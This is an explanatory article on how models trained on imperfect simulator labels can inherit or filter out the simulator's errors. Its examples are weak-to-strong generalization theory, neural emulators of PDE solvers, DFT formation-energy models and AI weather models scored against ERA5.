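mean of (f − t)² ≤ mean of (s − t)² − mean of (f − s)²

The student's true error is at most the teacher's true error minus the student's disagreement with the teacher. Charikar and colleagues call this disagreement the misfit. The theorem needs four assumptions:

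- The student trains by squared error.
- The functions that the student can represent form a convex set, which means that it can also represent any weighted average of two of them.
- One of those functions gives the true answers.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher's answers over the whole population of cases.

The convexity assumption holds when developers adjust only the last layer of a trained network, which is common. The teacher can be of any kind.

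In the proof, each possible set of answers is a point in space, and the squared distance between two points is the mean squared difference between their answers. The functions that the student can represent form a flat floor, and the truth is somewhere on it. The teacher is above the floor because the student cannot represent some of the teacher's errors. Training moves the student to the point on the floor nearest to the teacher, which is directly below it and is called its projection. Teacher, student and truth form a triangle with a right angle at the student, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance from teacher to truth is the sum of the other two squared distances.

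If the set of functions is convex but has edges, the angle at the student can be wider than a right angle but not narrower. If it were narrower, a small step from the student towards the truth would stay within the set, because the set is convex, and would end closer to the teacher. Training would then not have found the closest point. A wider angle puts the student closer to the truth than the equation gives, which is why the theorem has an inequality.

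Suppose a simulator calculates the temperature along a metal rod with a mean squared error of 25. The error has two uncorrelated parts: a smooth drift, which contributes 9, and a fine zigzag, which contributes 16. The true temperature also varies smoothly along the rod, and the model can represent only smooth curves. When it trains on the simulator's answers, it learns the true temperature plus the drift and filters out the zigzag. The model's mean squared error is therefore 9, lower than the simulator's 25, and its mean squared difference from the simulator is 16.

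The result depends on which parts of the error the model can represent:

| Simulator errors that the model can represent | Model's true squared error | Disagreement with the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Drift and zigzag | 25 | 0 |
| Drift only | 9 | 16 |
| Neither | 0 | 25 |

In each row, the disagreement equals the model's improvement over the simulator. An agreement score counts that disagreement as error, so it would rank these three models in the wrong order. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that students' gains were close to their disagreement with the teacher.

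Developers could measure improvement from the model's disagreement with the simulator, without any true answers, if they knew that the assumptions held. But the assumption that the model can represent the truth is hard to check without knowing the truth. Suppose the rod joins two metals, and the real temperature has a sharp kink at the joint. A model that can produce only smooth curves will smooth away the kink along with the simulator's zigzag, so its disagreement with the simulator will include a new error as well as a correction.

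*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact formula for this more general case, for models that learn by projection. The model's error is the error it inherits from the simulator plus the part of the truth it cannot represent. Its gain over the simulator is the error it filters out minus that missing part. If a second simulator gets the kink right and its only error is the drift of 9, and the kink contributes 16, the smooth model would again disagree with its simulator by 16, but its true error would be 25, compared with the simulator's 9. The same disagreement can therefore mean a large improvement or an equally large loss, and Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data cannot in general be used to determine which.

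The teacher's accuracy is no better as a guide to the student's accuracy. In another of their examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The worlds differ only in whether the student can represent the larger part of the teachers' error.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Charikar and colleagues relaxed two of their assumptions. If the student can only approximate the truth, or is trained on a limited number of labels, the inequality still holds with extra error terms. These terms shrink as the student's best possible fit to the truth improves and the number of labels grows.

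*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to classification, where a model gives probabilities for categories. The guarantee requires an unusual kind of training that measures the mismatch between student and teacher in the opposite direction from usual and averages many classifiers, for example 100.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirements for a convex set and a student that can represent the truth. It shows that the student's gain is at least its average disagreement with the teacher minus an explicit leftover term. This helps explain why a student that fits the teacher's labels perfectly gains nothing, even though it has no other labels to fit.

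In their account, the ideal student matches the average of the many teachers that could have produced it, so it loses the quirks of its particular teacher and keeps what those teachers have in common. This works well when the teacher is a trained model, because different training data would have produced a different teacher. A simulator is usually one fixed program, so there are no other teachers to average over, and the result by itself does not guarantee that the student will be more accurate than the simulator.

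In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) calculated how large the gain can be in simplified networks. In one case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so a tenfold reduction in the teacher's error would reduce the student's about a hundredfold. They also identified conditions under which the student does not improve at all. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) describes a similar division for linear models. The student copies the teacher on the patterns it learns well and suppresses the teacher's noise on the rest, but anything the teacher is structurally unable to represent limits the student's accuracy.

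### When the gain disappears

A student that can represent every error of its teacher will copy every error if it is trained on enough labels. In the geometric picture, the teacher then lies on the floor, so it is its own closest point there. A more flexible model is therefore not always safer, because it may be able to represent more of the simulator's mistakes as well as more of the truth.

Whether a student can improve on its teacher also depends on the number of labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied linear models in which the student has the same capacity as the teacher and trains by the same rule. The student can still improve on the teacher, but only if the number of labels falls within a certain range (or, in some conditions, one of two ranges). With too few labels it does not learn enough, and with too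 many it inherits the teacher's noise. When the student had more capacity than the teacher, extra labels helped in some conditions and eventually hurt in others. The paper also cites experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) on language models, in which adding teacher labels eventually removed the gain even for students much larger than their teachers.

Simulator labels are attractive because developers can produce as many as their computing resources allow, but training on more of them can make a model copy the simulator more completely, including its errors.

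The gain can also disappear because of a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps with most cases but has no real connection to the answer. A standard example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Most photographs show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model can do well by using the background, but it can then mislabel a cow on sand.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed a teacher that learns from one mixture of typical and untypical cases, then labels a second mixture for the student, where the share of untypical cases may differ. The student always improves on the teacher if the shares are the same and it has enough labels. As the shares move apart, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels. Experiments on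 real classification tasks supported the theory. As a partial remedy, Liu and colleagues retrained the student on the cases where it was most confident, which consistently improved the results across ten teacher-student pairs.

Something similar could happen with a simulator whose developers adjusted it to fit one family of materials and then used it to label another.

### Emulators that beat their solvers

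The experiments on language models use a weak AI model as the teacher, but Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, used simulators. They worked with equations that describe how a quantity such as heat or fluid speed varies across space and time. A solver is a program that calculates approximate solutions to such equations, and an emulator is a network that learns to imitate a solver. Koehler and Thuerey trained emulators only on the output of deliberately crude solvers, then compared the emulators and the solvers with more accurate solutions of the same equations.

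Their simplest example is a substance that a current carries at constant speed. The crude solver wrongly flattens waves in the substance, especially short ones. Koehler and Thuerey fitted an emulator with just two adjustable numbers to the solver's output for waves of a single length. On shorter waves, absent from its training data, the emulator was closer to the exact solution than the solver was, provided that the time steps were large enough for the solver to make substantial errors. The emulator was too simple to copy the solver's error at every wavelength. This is the same filtering as in the metal rod example, except that the improvement appeared only on cases unlike the training data.

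Neural networks gave similar results. They were no better than the solver on the first time step, which they were trained to match. But over many steps, nearly every type of network became more accurate than the solver because its errors built up more slowly. When the starting conditions contained wavelengths absent from the training data, only a network that calculates each point from nearby points stayed more accurate.

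In a harder example with shock waves, the solver cut its calculations short, so it moved the shocks at the wrong speed. A network trained only on the early stages, before any shocks formed, later moved them more accurately than the solver for a limited time. Outside such controlled tests, the AI weather model GraphCast also did not reproduce some errors in ERA5, its training data.

The network's advantage over the solver depended on the equation, the type of network and how far ahead the network had to predict. It also seemed to require a solver inaccurate enough to leave room for improvement. Koehler and Thuerey do not present the advantage as a general rule, and they cite Mohan and colleagues (2024), who found that networks trained on flawed simulations can learn the flaws.

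Whether a model can become more accurate than its simulator also depends on the kind of error. Koehler and Thuerey's solvers used the right equation but solved it inaccurately, and the emulators avoided some of the resulting numerical errors. If the equation itself leaves out part of the physics, a network's bias toward simple or local patterns is much less likely to correct the omission.

Koehler and Thuerey needed solutions more accurate than the emulators' training data to detect the improvement. They too warn that testing against the solver that produced the training data can give a better emulator a worse score.

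## How much simulator error do materials models inherit?

For materials, researchers can compare both the model and the simulator with laboratory measurements. Chemists have measured the formation energies of a few thousand compounds, and DFT databases contain calculated values for many of them. The comparison shows how much of DFT's error a model inherits from DFT labels, and how much of that error a few hundred measurements can remove.

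### Formation energy and stability

The formation energy of a compound is the energy it takes to make the compound from its pure elements:

formation energy = energy of the compound − energy of the same atoms as pure elements

Researchers usually state formation energy per atom, and thousandths of an electronvolt per atom (meV/atom) are a convenient unit. A negative value means that the compound gives off energy when it forms, so it does not tend to separate into its elements, though it might still turn into other compounds.

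Suppose elements A and B form a known compound AB with a formation energy of −500 meV/atom, and someone proposes a new compound, A₃B, with a formation energy of −200 meV/atom. Two atoms of A and one unit of AB contain the same four atoms as A₃B, but their average formation energy is −250 meV/atom. A₃B could therefore lower its energy by 50 meV/atom by splitting into A and AB, so chemists would expect it to be unstable. They call this difference its energy above the hull, where the hull is the lowest energy that any mixture of known substances can reach at each composition.

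Stability therefore depends on a small difference between large numbers. Xie, Bapst and colleagues (2021), in *Atomistic graph networks for experimental materials property prediction*, put this difference at about a tenth of the formation energy, typically. If DFT made A₃B's energy 60 meV/atom too low and got AB right, A₃B would look stable. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2021) write in *Calibrating DFT formation enthalpy calculations by multi-fidelity machine learning* that 100 meV/atom can separate an easily made material from one that is almost impossible to make. The hull is only a guide, though, because an unstable compound can survive if it breaks down slowly enough.

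### Training on DFT, then on measurements

In an early demonstration, *Moving closer to experimental level materials property prediction using AI*, Jha, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict formation energy from a crystal's composition and structure. They first trained it on about 350,000 calculations from the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD), then fine-tuned it by continuing the training on 522 measurements. They tested it on 137 other measurements and repeated the experiment with two smaller DFT databases, the Materials Project and JARVIS.

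| Training data | Average difference from its own DFT database (meV/atom) | Average difference from measurements (meV/atom) |
|---|---|---|
| OQMD | 42 | 120 |
| Materials Project | 97 | 97 |
| JARVIS | 144 | 147 |
| Measurements only | not tested | 327 |
| OQMD, then measurements | not tested | 64 |
| Materials Project, then measurements | not tested | 78 |
| JARVIS, then measurements | not tested | 87 |

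The OQMD network's agreement with DFT made it look nearly three times as accurate as it was. The Materials Project network agreed much less well with its own labels but was closer to the measurements. The two columns cover different materials, since far more compounds have calculated values than measured ones. The DFT labels were still very useful, since adding them to 522 measurements reduced the error from 327 to 64.

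On the 125 test compounds that were also in OQMD, DFT missed the measurements by 78 meV/atom and the fine-tuned network by 65. The network's advantage over the other databases was much smaller, with errors of 68 against 71 for the Materials Project and 71 against 72 for JARVIS. The paper's headline comparison, 64 for the network against more than 76 for DFT, makes the advantage look more general than it is, because the DFT figure includes compounds from the network's training set.

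If the argument about agreement is right, fine-tuning should have worsened the network's score against OQMD, since it moved the network's answers away from DFT and towards the measurements. Jha and colleagues did not test this, and their averages don't show whether the score worsened. On the 125 shared compounds, the fine-tuned network's average difference from DFT must lie between 13 (78 − 65) and 143 (78 + 65), and the original network's 42 falls inside that range. The rise that Rautela and colleagues found in their fluid models is still the more direct evidence.

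In an earlier study, *Enhancing materials property prediction by leveraging computational and experimental data*, Jha, Choudhary and colleagues (2019) found that closer agreement with DFT does not always bring better accuracy. They used a network whose only input was a material's composition, and trained one version on the Materials Project from scratch and another on OQMD first and then on the Materials Project. The second version's average difference from the Materials Project's values was about a quarter smaller, at 25 meV/atom instead of 33. The two versions' average differences from measurements were practically the same, at 161 and 162 meV/atom. When they used JARVIS in place of the Materials Project, training on OQMD first improved both agreement with DFT and accuracy against measurements.

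### Is DFT's error a lower limit?

A model trained on DFT alone can have a smaller error against experiment than DFT does, because a model that cannot represent some of DFT's errors can filter them out. DFT's error is therefore not, in general, a "lower bound" on the error of such models, as both papers call it. The papers also say that the network's error against DFT adds to DFT's own error. The two do add up for the 2022 OQMD network (78 + 42 = 120), but the same sum gives 168 for the Materials Project network and 216 for the JARVIS network, whose actual errors were 97 and 147. Even allowing for the different test materials, some of the networks' departures from DFT must have cancelled DFT's errors.

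The best direct test of the claim is more recent. Arróyave, Saal and Shin (2026), in *ORCHID*, compared eight machine-learned potentials with 1,138 measurements of 455 compounds. A machine-learned potential is a model that predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms, usually after training on DFT calculations. The errors of the eight potentials had spreads equivalent to about 89 to 101 meV/atom, and their DFT reference, the Materials Project, had a spread of 91. None of the differences from DFT was larger than chance could explain. (A spread measures how widely errors scatter, so it would miss an error that was the same for every compound.)

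The potentials also erred on the same compounds as DFT. The correlation between their errors and DFT's ranged from 0.961 to 0.997, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. Some correlation is inevitable, because an error in a measurement makes both the potential and DFT look wrong. With the measurement error that Arróyave and colleagues assumed, about 33 meV/atom, this effect alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.13. The potentials and DFT also shared crystal structures and empirical corrections, but the high correlation strongly suggests that these models inherited nearly all of DFT's error. The "lower bound" therefore describes these eight models well, although it does not hold in general.

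### Better labels and learned corrections

If models inherit so much, better labels should give better models. Reents, Bercx and Pizzi (2026) tested this on more than a thousand compounds in *Correcting DFT formation energies towards experimental accuracy using foundational MLIPs*. They began with PBE and PBEsol, two widely used versions of DFT. Both gave formation energies that differed from the measurements by more than 170 meV/atom on average. The values were about 130 meV/atom too high on average, so most of the error was in one direction, making compounds look less stable than they are.

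They then used PET-OMATPES, a potential trained on r²SCAN, a version of DFT that is more accurate and takes more computation. On the crystal structures from PBEsol, its average error was 85 meV/atom and its bias was zero. The potential was therefore much more accurate than the simulators behind most existing databases.

The potential was not clearly more accurate than r²SCAN, the simulator it had learned from. Reents and colleagues could not compare the two directly because no r²SCAN calculations existed for this database. Gong and colleagues reported an r²SCAN error of about 83 for a different set of 122 materials, as expected if the potential had inherited r²SCAN's error and added little of its own.

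Finally, Reents and colleagues trained a small model to predict the gap between the calculated and measured values, then added its prediction to the calculation as a correction. They trained it on 80% of 1,384 compounds and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 30 random splits. The correction reduced PBEsol's error from 178 to 52 meV/atom and the potential's from 85 to about 50, so the choice of starting simulator hardly mattered after correction.

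Even in the split with the best average result, the correction increased the error for 23% of the test compounds, by 37 meV/atom on average.

### Errors in the measurements

Some of the remaining 50 meV/atom is measurement error. Reents and colleagues put the experimental uncertainty at about 25 meV/atom, but cite evidence that it may exceed 70 meV/atom across databases.

The estimates vary partly because they are made in different ways. One way is to use the uncertainty reported with each measurement, which averaged 23 meV/atom for the 499 materials that Gong and colleagues checked. Another is to compare separate measurements of the same compound, which usually gives a larger figure. In *The Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD)*, Kirklin, Saal and colleagues (2015) compared two databases of measurements and found an average difference of 82 meV/atom for 75 compounds of metals that appeared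 in both. DFT differed from the measurements by only 71 meV/atom for compounds of this kind. Jha and colleagues (2022) compared another pair of collections and found an average difference of 54 meV/atom for 67 compounds.

A difference between two measurements contains the errors of both. If those errors are independent and similar in size, an average difference of 82 implies an average error of about 58 in a single measurement.

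Measurements also serve as references, so the same algebra applies to them as to simulator labels. If measurements are typically wrong by 25 meV/atom, a model that typically differs from them by 50 meV/atom has a true error of about 43 meV/atom, assuming independent errors. If the measurements are typically wrong by 50 meV/atom, the same model could be perfect. A model that then matches the same measurements more closely might only have learned the errors that particular laboratories tend to make.

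Where DFT and measurement disagree most, another published value can sometimes show which was wrong. Kirklin and colleagues searched the literature for such values and listed 14 compounds. For six of these, the second value was much closer to DFT. The measured formation energy of lithium niobate was −5,660 meV/atom in their database and −2,774 in another publication, while DFT gave −2,739. For the other eight, the second value roughly confirmed the first. Two measurements of silicon hexaboride gave −173 and −181 meV/atom, while DFT gave +455.

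This makes it risky to use DFT to decide which measurements to trust. Reents and colleagues discarded measurements that differed from OQMD's value by more than 500 meV/atom. The rule removed only 13 compounds, so it can't have changed their averages much. But if it were applied to the values in the 2015 list, it would remove both lithium niobate, where the measurement was probably wrong, and silicon hexaboride, where the DFT value was probably wrong.

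Another possible problem is that the 1,963 measurements in the 2019 study by Jha and colleagues cover only 1,642 formulas, so a random split can put the same compound in both the training and the test set. Xie and colleagues split the same collection to prevent this, and a similar network still achieved an error of 65 meV/atom, so the repeats do not explain the gain from fine-tuning.

### Databases adjusted to fit measurements

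Many DFT labels already contain information from experiments. A formation energy depends on the energies of the pure elements, and DFT calculates some of these poorly, especially that of oxygen gas. DFT databases also describe matter at absolute zero, while chemists usually measure at room temperature. Kirklin and colleagues therefore replaced the calculated energies of 13 elements with the values that best fitted the measured compounds, and made further corrections to the oxides of certain metals. This reduced OQMD's bias from 105 to 20 meV/atom and its average error from 136 to 96 meV/atom. OQMD distributes the adjusted values. The Materials Project makes similar adjustments, but JARVIS does not.

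A network trained "only on DFT" from OQMD has therefore learned indirectly from measurements. The adjustment also complicates comparisons between DFT and other methods. Kirklin and colleagues acknowledge that OQMD had a "natural advantage" over the Materials Project in their comparison, because they tested OQMD on the same compounds they had used to fit its corrections. The 2022 comparison between OQMD and the fine-tuned network probably also favours DFT, because the network had not seen the test measurements, while OQMD's corrections may have used some of them.

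Adjustment is one reason why published figures for "DFT's error" differ so much:

| Source | Calculated values | Average error (meV/atom) |
|---|---|---|
| Kirklin and colleagues | OQMD before adjustment | 136 |
| Kirklin and colleagues | OQMD after adjustment | 96 |
| Jha and colleagues, 2022 | OQMD after adjustment, 125 test compounds | 78 |
| Gong and colleagues | Materials Project after adjustment | 96 |
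| Reents and colleagues | PBEsol without adjustment | 178 |

The choice of compounds also affects these figures. A model with an error of 85 would be more accurate than most of the rows but less accurate than one of them, so calling a model "more accurate than DFT" means little without specifying the version of DFT, the adjustments and the compounds.

Two DFT databases can also agree with each other and both be wrong. For 563 compounds that needed no adjustment, Kirklin and colleagues found that OQMD and the Materials Project differed from each other by only 28 meV/atom on average, but from the measurements by 93 and 86 meV/atom, respectively.

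### From formation energy to stability

A fixed correction to an element's energy often doesn't change a compound's predicted stability. When a compound splits into other compounds, the number of oxygen atoms stays the same, so a correction per oxygen atom cancels out. DFT's own errors also partly cancel, as they do in reaction energies, and they cancel more fully than a learned model's. A model can therefore be better than DFT at predicting formation energies but no better at predicting stability.

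Xie and colleagues at DeepMind fine-tuned a network that had an error of 59 meV/atom against measured formation energies, compared with 145 for DFT. They then used the measured values to calculate how much energy each compound would gain or lose by splitting into others. DFT predicted these differences best, although the network's errors were similar in size.

They also compared the network's stability predictions with DFT's for a larger set of compounds. The median difference was 37 meV/atom, and DFT's typical error for such quantities is about 70 meV/atom. They concluded that they could not tell from this whether the network was slightly worse than DFT, equally good or better.

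Gong and colleagues were more optimistic about their own learned correction, which reduced the Materials Project's error from 96 to 62 meV/atom on 229 test compounds. To check relative stability, they compared predicted and measured energy differences for 20 pairs of compounds, each pair made of the same elements. They concluded that the corrected values were better. The average error was lower, at about 85 against DFT's 109, but the corrected values were closer to the measurement for only 10 of the 20 pairs. Nearly all of the average improvement came from two pairs, one of tungsten borides and one of manganese antimonides.

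Reents and colleagues were concerned that a correction could disturb DFT's relative energies, so they counted how often it changed a material's classification as stable or unstable. They chose a correction that rarely did this but still improved formation energies. This is a reasonable precaution, given how well DFT's errors cancel. But the rate of changes measures agreement with DFT, so even justified changes count against a correction. Reents and colleagues recognised that some of the changes were probably improvements.

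Another check is whether anyone has made the material. Gong and colleagues found 800 materials that were more than 160 meV/atom above the hull in the Materials Project but less than 60 meV/atom above it with their corrected energies. Chemists had already made around 100 of these. The most extreme was MnSnIr, a compound of manganese, tin and iridium, which was 512 meV/atom above the hull in DFT and exactly on it after the correction.

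About 1,000 materials showed the opposite disagreement: they were close to stable according to DFT but clearly unstable after the correction. Chemists have made at least one of these too, LiNbGeO₅, which is on the hull according to DFT but 433 meV/atom above it after the correction. Most of these materials contain four or five elements, but the correction was trained almost entirely on measurements of compounds with two or three, so it was probably wrong in many cases.

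Success in the laboratory is also an imperfect test of stability. Chemists can sometimes make a material that is not the most stable arrangement of its atoms, and a failed attempt may only mean that they used the wrong recipe. The 100 materials that DFT had rated unstable are good evidence that it makes mistakes of this kind. Showing that the correction predicts synthesis better overall would also require counting how many of the other 1,000 materials chemists have made.

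## What happens when AI weather models are scored against a reanalysis?

Meteorologists have far more measurements than materials researchers do. By 2019, about 24 million observations a day went into ERA5, the reanalysis used to train most AI weather models. But a physics model still fills the gaps between observations, and developers often score their AI models against ERA5 too. An error in ERA5 can therefore affect both what an AI model learns and how well it scores.

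### How ECMWF makes ERA5

ERA5 gives the hourly state of the atmosphere on a global grid with points about 31 km apart. Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026) describe how ECMWF produces it in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast*. The physics model starts from the last reconstructed state and makes a short forecast, called the background. ECMWF's software then adjusts the background to fit observations from a 12-hour period, weighting the background and the observations by their expected accuracy. Meteorologists call the result an analysis, and the next background starts from it.

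The temperature two metres above the ground, roughly what a weather report gives, comes from a separate, simpler procedure. It runs for 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00 UTC each day.

1. The software works out the background temperature at each weather station and corrects for any difference in altitude.
2. It subtracts this from the station's reading. If the two differ by more than 7.5°C, it rejects the reading.
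3. At each grid point, it takes the differences from the 50 nearest stations and adds a weighted sum of them to the background.

A lone station that reads 2°C above the background would raise the reanalysis temperature at its location by about 0.7°C, given the error sizes ECMWF assumes. If a station has no reading for the right time, the software uses the one closest in time within three hours, or the later one if two are equally close.

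AI developers like ERA5 because it is complete. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. Training it requires the state of the whole atmosphere at every step, which no network of instruments provides. ERA5 provides decades of such data for free, and its complete grid is just as convenient for scoring. Forecasts often start from ERA5 too. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) starts every forecast from ERA5 and also uses it as the reference.

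### A cold patch over Ethiopia

To study GraphCast's mistakes, Christensen and colleagues started it from ERA5 every six hours from 2014 to 2016, made a single six-hour forecast each time, and subtracted ERA5's temperature from the result. GraphCast was sometimes up to 5°C colder than ERA5 over the Ethiopian Highlands, in a patch about 1,000 km across. This happened almost only at 06:00 UTC, and on about 7% of dates.

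On a scoreboard this would simply count as a fault in GraphCast. Christensen and colleagues took that possibility seriously, since some brief kind of weather might appear in the reanalysis but be hard to forecast. Several checks counted against it:

- From one day to the next, GraphCast's forecasts for the region varied smoothly, while ERA5 jumped on the dates in question.
- ECMWF also produces an analysis for its daily forecasts, which jumped in the same way as ERA5. The background forecasts behind it, from the physics model, were as smooth as GraphCast's.
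- Cloud, evaporation, rainfall and humidity in ERA5 were no different on the affected mornings.
- ERA5's temperatures for the ground surface and for the air higher up did not jump, although a real warming of this size should have shown up there too.

These checks made it likely that ERA5 contained an error, but they all relied on closely related sources. GraphCast was trained on ERA5. ERA5 and the background forecasts both came from ECMWF's physics model, so in principle both could have missed the same real weather.

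The ECMWF members of the team found the cause in the station reports. A cluster of Ethiopian stations often sends no report at 06:00 UTC (9 a.m. local time) but does send one at 09:00 UTC (noon). The software has a background forecast only for 06:00, so it was comparing noon readings with a forecast for 9 a.m. The team had first suspected that the region had too few stations, since only 20 to 30 readings typically cover an area about 700 km across.

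Ethiopian mornings warm up quickly, so the difference was usually above the 7.5°C limit and the software rejected the reading. Occasionally the difference was just small enough to pass, and the noon readings, though possibly accurate, then warmed the analysis over a large area. The same stations often also report at 03:00 UTC, which is equally near in time, and those readings would have cooled the analysis instead. But the software uses the later reading, so the error was always warm.

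The same fault appears in other years, on 8% of mornings in 1980 and 0.5% in 2000. ERA5's uncertainty estimate only slightly indicated the problem. ECMWF produces ten extra versions of the reanalysis at lower resolution, and the spread between them is supposed to indicate where ERA5 is unreliable. On the dates when GraphCast and ERA5 differed most at Addis Ababa, by about 3°C, the spread was 0.51°C, compared with about 0.45°C on other dates.

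Christensen and colleagues used the disagreement between GraphCast and ERA5 to find places to investigate, but they could not determine from it which of the two was wrong. GraphCast differs from ERA5 everywhere to some extent, usually because forecasts are imperfect. At Nairobi, for example, they attribute the differences mainly to ordinary forecast error. Their maps for 1980 and 1990 show many other patches that might be worth investigating, but until somebody traces the observations behind them, these could be errors in either GraphCast or ERA5. They still recommend comparing AI forecasts with reanalyses because it is a fast way to find suspicious places.

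### What GraphCast had absorbed

GraphCast is trained to minimize squared error, so when its inputs don't distinguish two situations, it learns to predict the average of their outcomes. Suppose ERA5 were 3°C too warm on 7% of mornings, and GraphCast's inputs didn't indicate which ones. GraphCast would then minimize its squared error by predicting about 0.2°C too warm every morning.

Christensen and colleagues looked for this kind of hedging. They removed the affected dates and found that GraphCast was on average 0.14°C warmer than ERA5 in the region at 06:00 UTC. This Ethiopian bias was warmer than the bias in 98.8% of about 186,000 randomly chosen land areas of the same size. But GraphCast is slightly too cold over most land, and cold biases of 0.14°C are common, so a bias of this size is not unusual. The result is consistent with GraphCast having learned some of ERA5's error, but does not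 prove it.

They found a second trace in forecasts that started from a faulty analysis. Six hours later, these forecasts were on average 0.15°C too cold, compared with 0.045°C on other days. Both effects are small next to the starting error of about 3°C, so GraphCast ignored most of the fault. It may have done so because the surface temperature on those mornings did not match the temperatures higher up.

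On the affected mornings, GraphCast was more accurate than the data it was trained on, and its score was worse as a result. In that region and at that hour, these dates alone would give a perfect forecast a mean squared error of about 0.6 against ERA5 (3² × 7%), but they would add no error for a model that reproduced the jumps.

GraphCast probably learned little of the error because the error was intermittent. If the late readings had passed the limit every day, the extra warmth would have looked like part of the Ethiopian climate, and GraphCast would almost certainly have learned it.

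### Rankings that change with the reference

The analysis that ECMWF makes for its daily forecasts can also serve as a reference. Researchers call it HRES-fc0 because it is hour zero of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, HRES. It has a 9 km grid and uses a newer physics model and more observations than ERA5.

The two references, ERA5 and HRES-fc0, often disagree about extreme weather. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, counted how often temperatures over land in 2022 broke the local record for 1979–2017, with each grid point at each time as a separate case. ERA5 contained about 623,000 record-breaking cases and HRES-fc0 about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both.

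Wessel and colleagues then compared AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points that together give a probability for each outcome. They scored the probabilities of record heat with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). Two operational AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, had been trained on HRES-fc0. WeatherGen is a version of GenCast, an earlier model trained only on ERA5.

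| AI model | Data it was last trained on | Record heat, scored against HRES-fc0 | Record heat, scored against ERA5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | HRES-fc0 | 24% better than the physics ensemble at three days | Worse than the physics ensemble at three days |
| WeatherGen | HRES-fc0 | 21% better at three days | Worse at three days |
| GenCast | ERA5 | Worst of all the models | Clearly better than the physics ensemble |

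With either reference, at least one AI model beats the physics ensemble, but which one depends on the training data. The comparison is imperfect because the forecasts started from different analyses and covered different years, 2020 for GenCast and 2022 for the others.

A better controlled comparison uses the physics forecasts alone. Weather services often correct these forecasts statistically, by fitting a formula to past forecasts and outcomes. Wessel and colleagues fitted the same kind of correction to HRES-fc0 and then to ERA5. The version fitted to HRES-fc0 improved the overall temperature score at three days by 14% when HRES-fc0 was the reference, but barely improved it when ERA5 was. The version fitted to ERA5 beat both operational AI models when ERA5 was the reference. Because the underlying forecasts were identical, much of what the correction captured must have been specific to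 one reference.

The same forecast of record heat can count as a hit when scored against HRES-fc0 and as a false alarm when scored against ERA5. Most of the operational models' losses against ERA5 came from cases like this. The scores changed especially in mountains, where HRES-fc0's 9 km grid shows peaks and valleys that ERA5's 31 km grid smooths out. Partly for this reason, Wessel and colleagues consider HRES-fc0 more reliable.

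In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) scored existing two-day forecasts for 2020 on a fixed set of record hot and cold cases, changing only the reference. The AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all had smaller temperature errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when scored against HRES-fc0. For record winds, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either reference.

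Getting the same result with both references is reassuring, but the two can share errors. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that the Ethiopian fault, for example, is in both ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* seems to contradict these results, because its rankings stayed broadly the same when the operational analysis replaced ERA5. Two features of its method probably explain the difference. When scoring against the operational analysis, it used versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from that analysis, so the forecasts changed along with the reference. It also recalibrated every forecast to the reference before scoring it, which removes much of any steady difference between forecast and reference. It then ranked the forecasts by how much useful information they contained after recalibration,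 which may well depend less on the reference.

### The same forecasts against weather stations

To decide between ERA5 and HRES-fc0, Wessel and colleagues used readings from 5,778 weather stations and defined records from each station's own history. The operational AI models beat the physics ensemble, which matches the ranking from HRES-fc0. For record heat at three days, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% better than the ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 7% better. These gains are much smaller than the 24% and 21% against HRES-fc0, although the stations also cover different places.

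*A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal in the other direction. It compares wind forecasts from HRES and two AI models trained on ERA5, GraphCast and FourCastNet 3, with readings from 12 stations between 2016 and 2022. It also scores the forecasts against ERA5 at the same locations, and ERA5 itself against the stations.

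| Source of wind speed | Typical error against ERA5 (m/s) | Typical error against stations (m/s) | Average bias against ERA5 (m/s) | Average bias against stations (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1.31 | 2.89 | −0.32 | −1.21 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 1.24 | 2.96 | +0.04 | −0.85 |
| GraphCast | 1.14 | 2.94 | −0.37 | −1.26 |
| ERA5 | – | 2.71 | – | −0.89 |

HRES ranked last when scored against ERA5 and first when scored against the stations. Its lead at the stations was very small, and after Chen and colleagues accounted for having only 12 stations, only its lead over FourCastNet 3 was statistically clear. It is safer to conclude that the AI models' advantage disappeared than that HRES was better. The change in the size of the errors was much larger than HRES's lead, with GraphCast's error about two and a half times as large against the stations as against ERA5.

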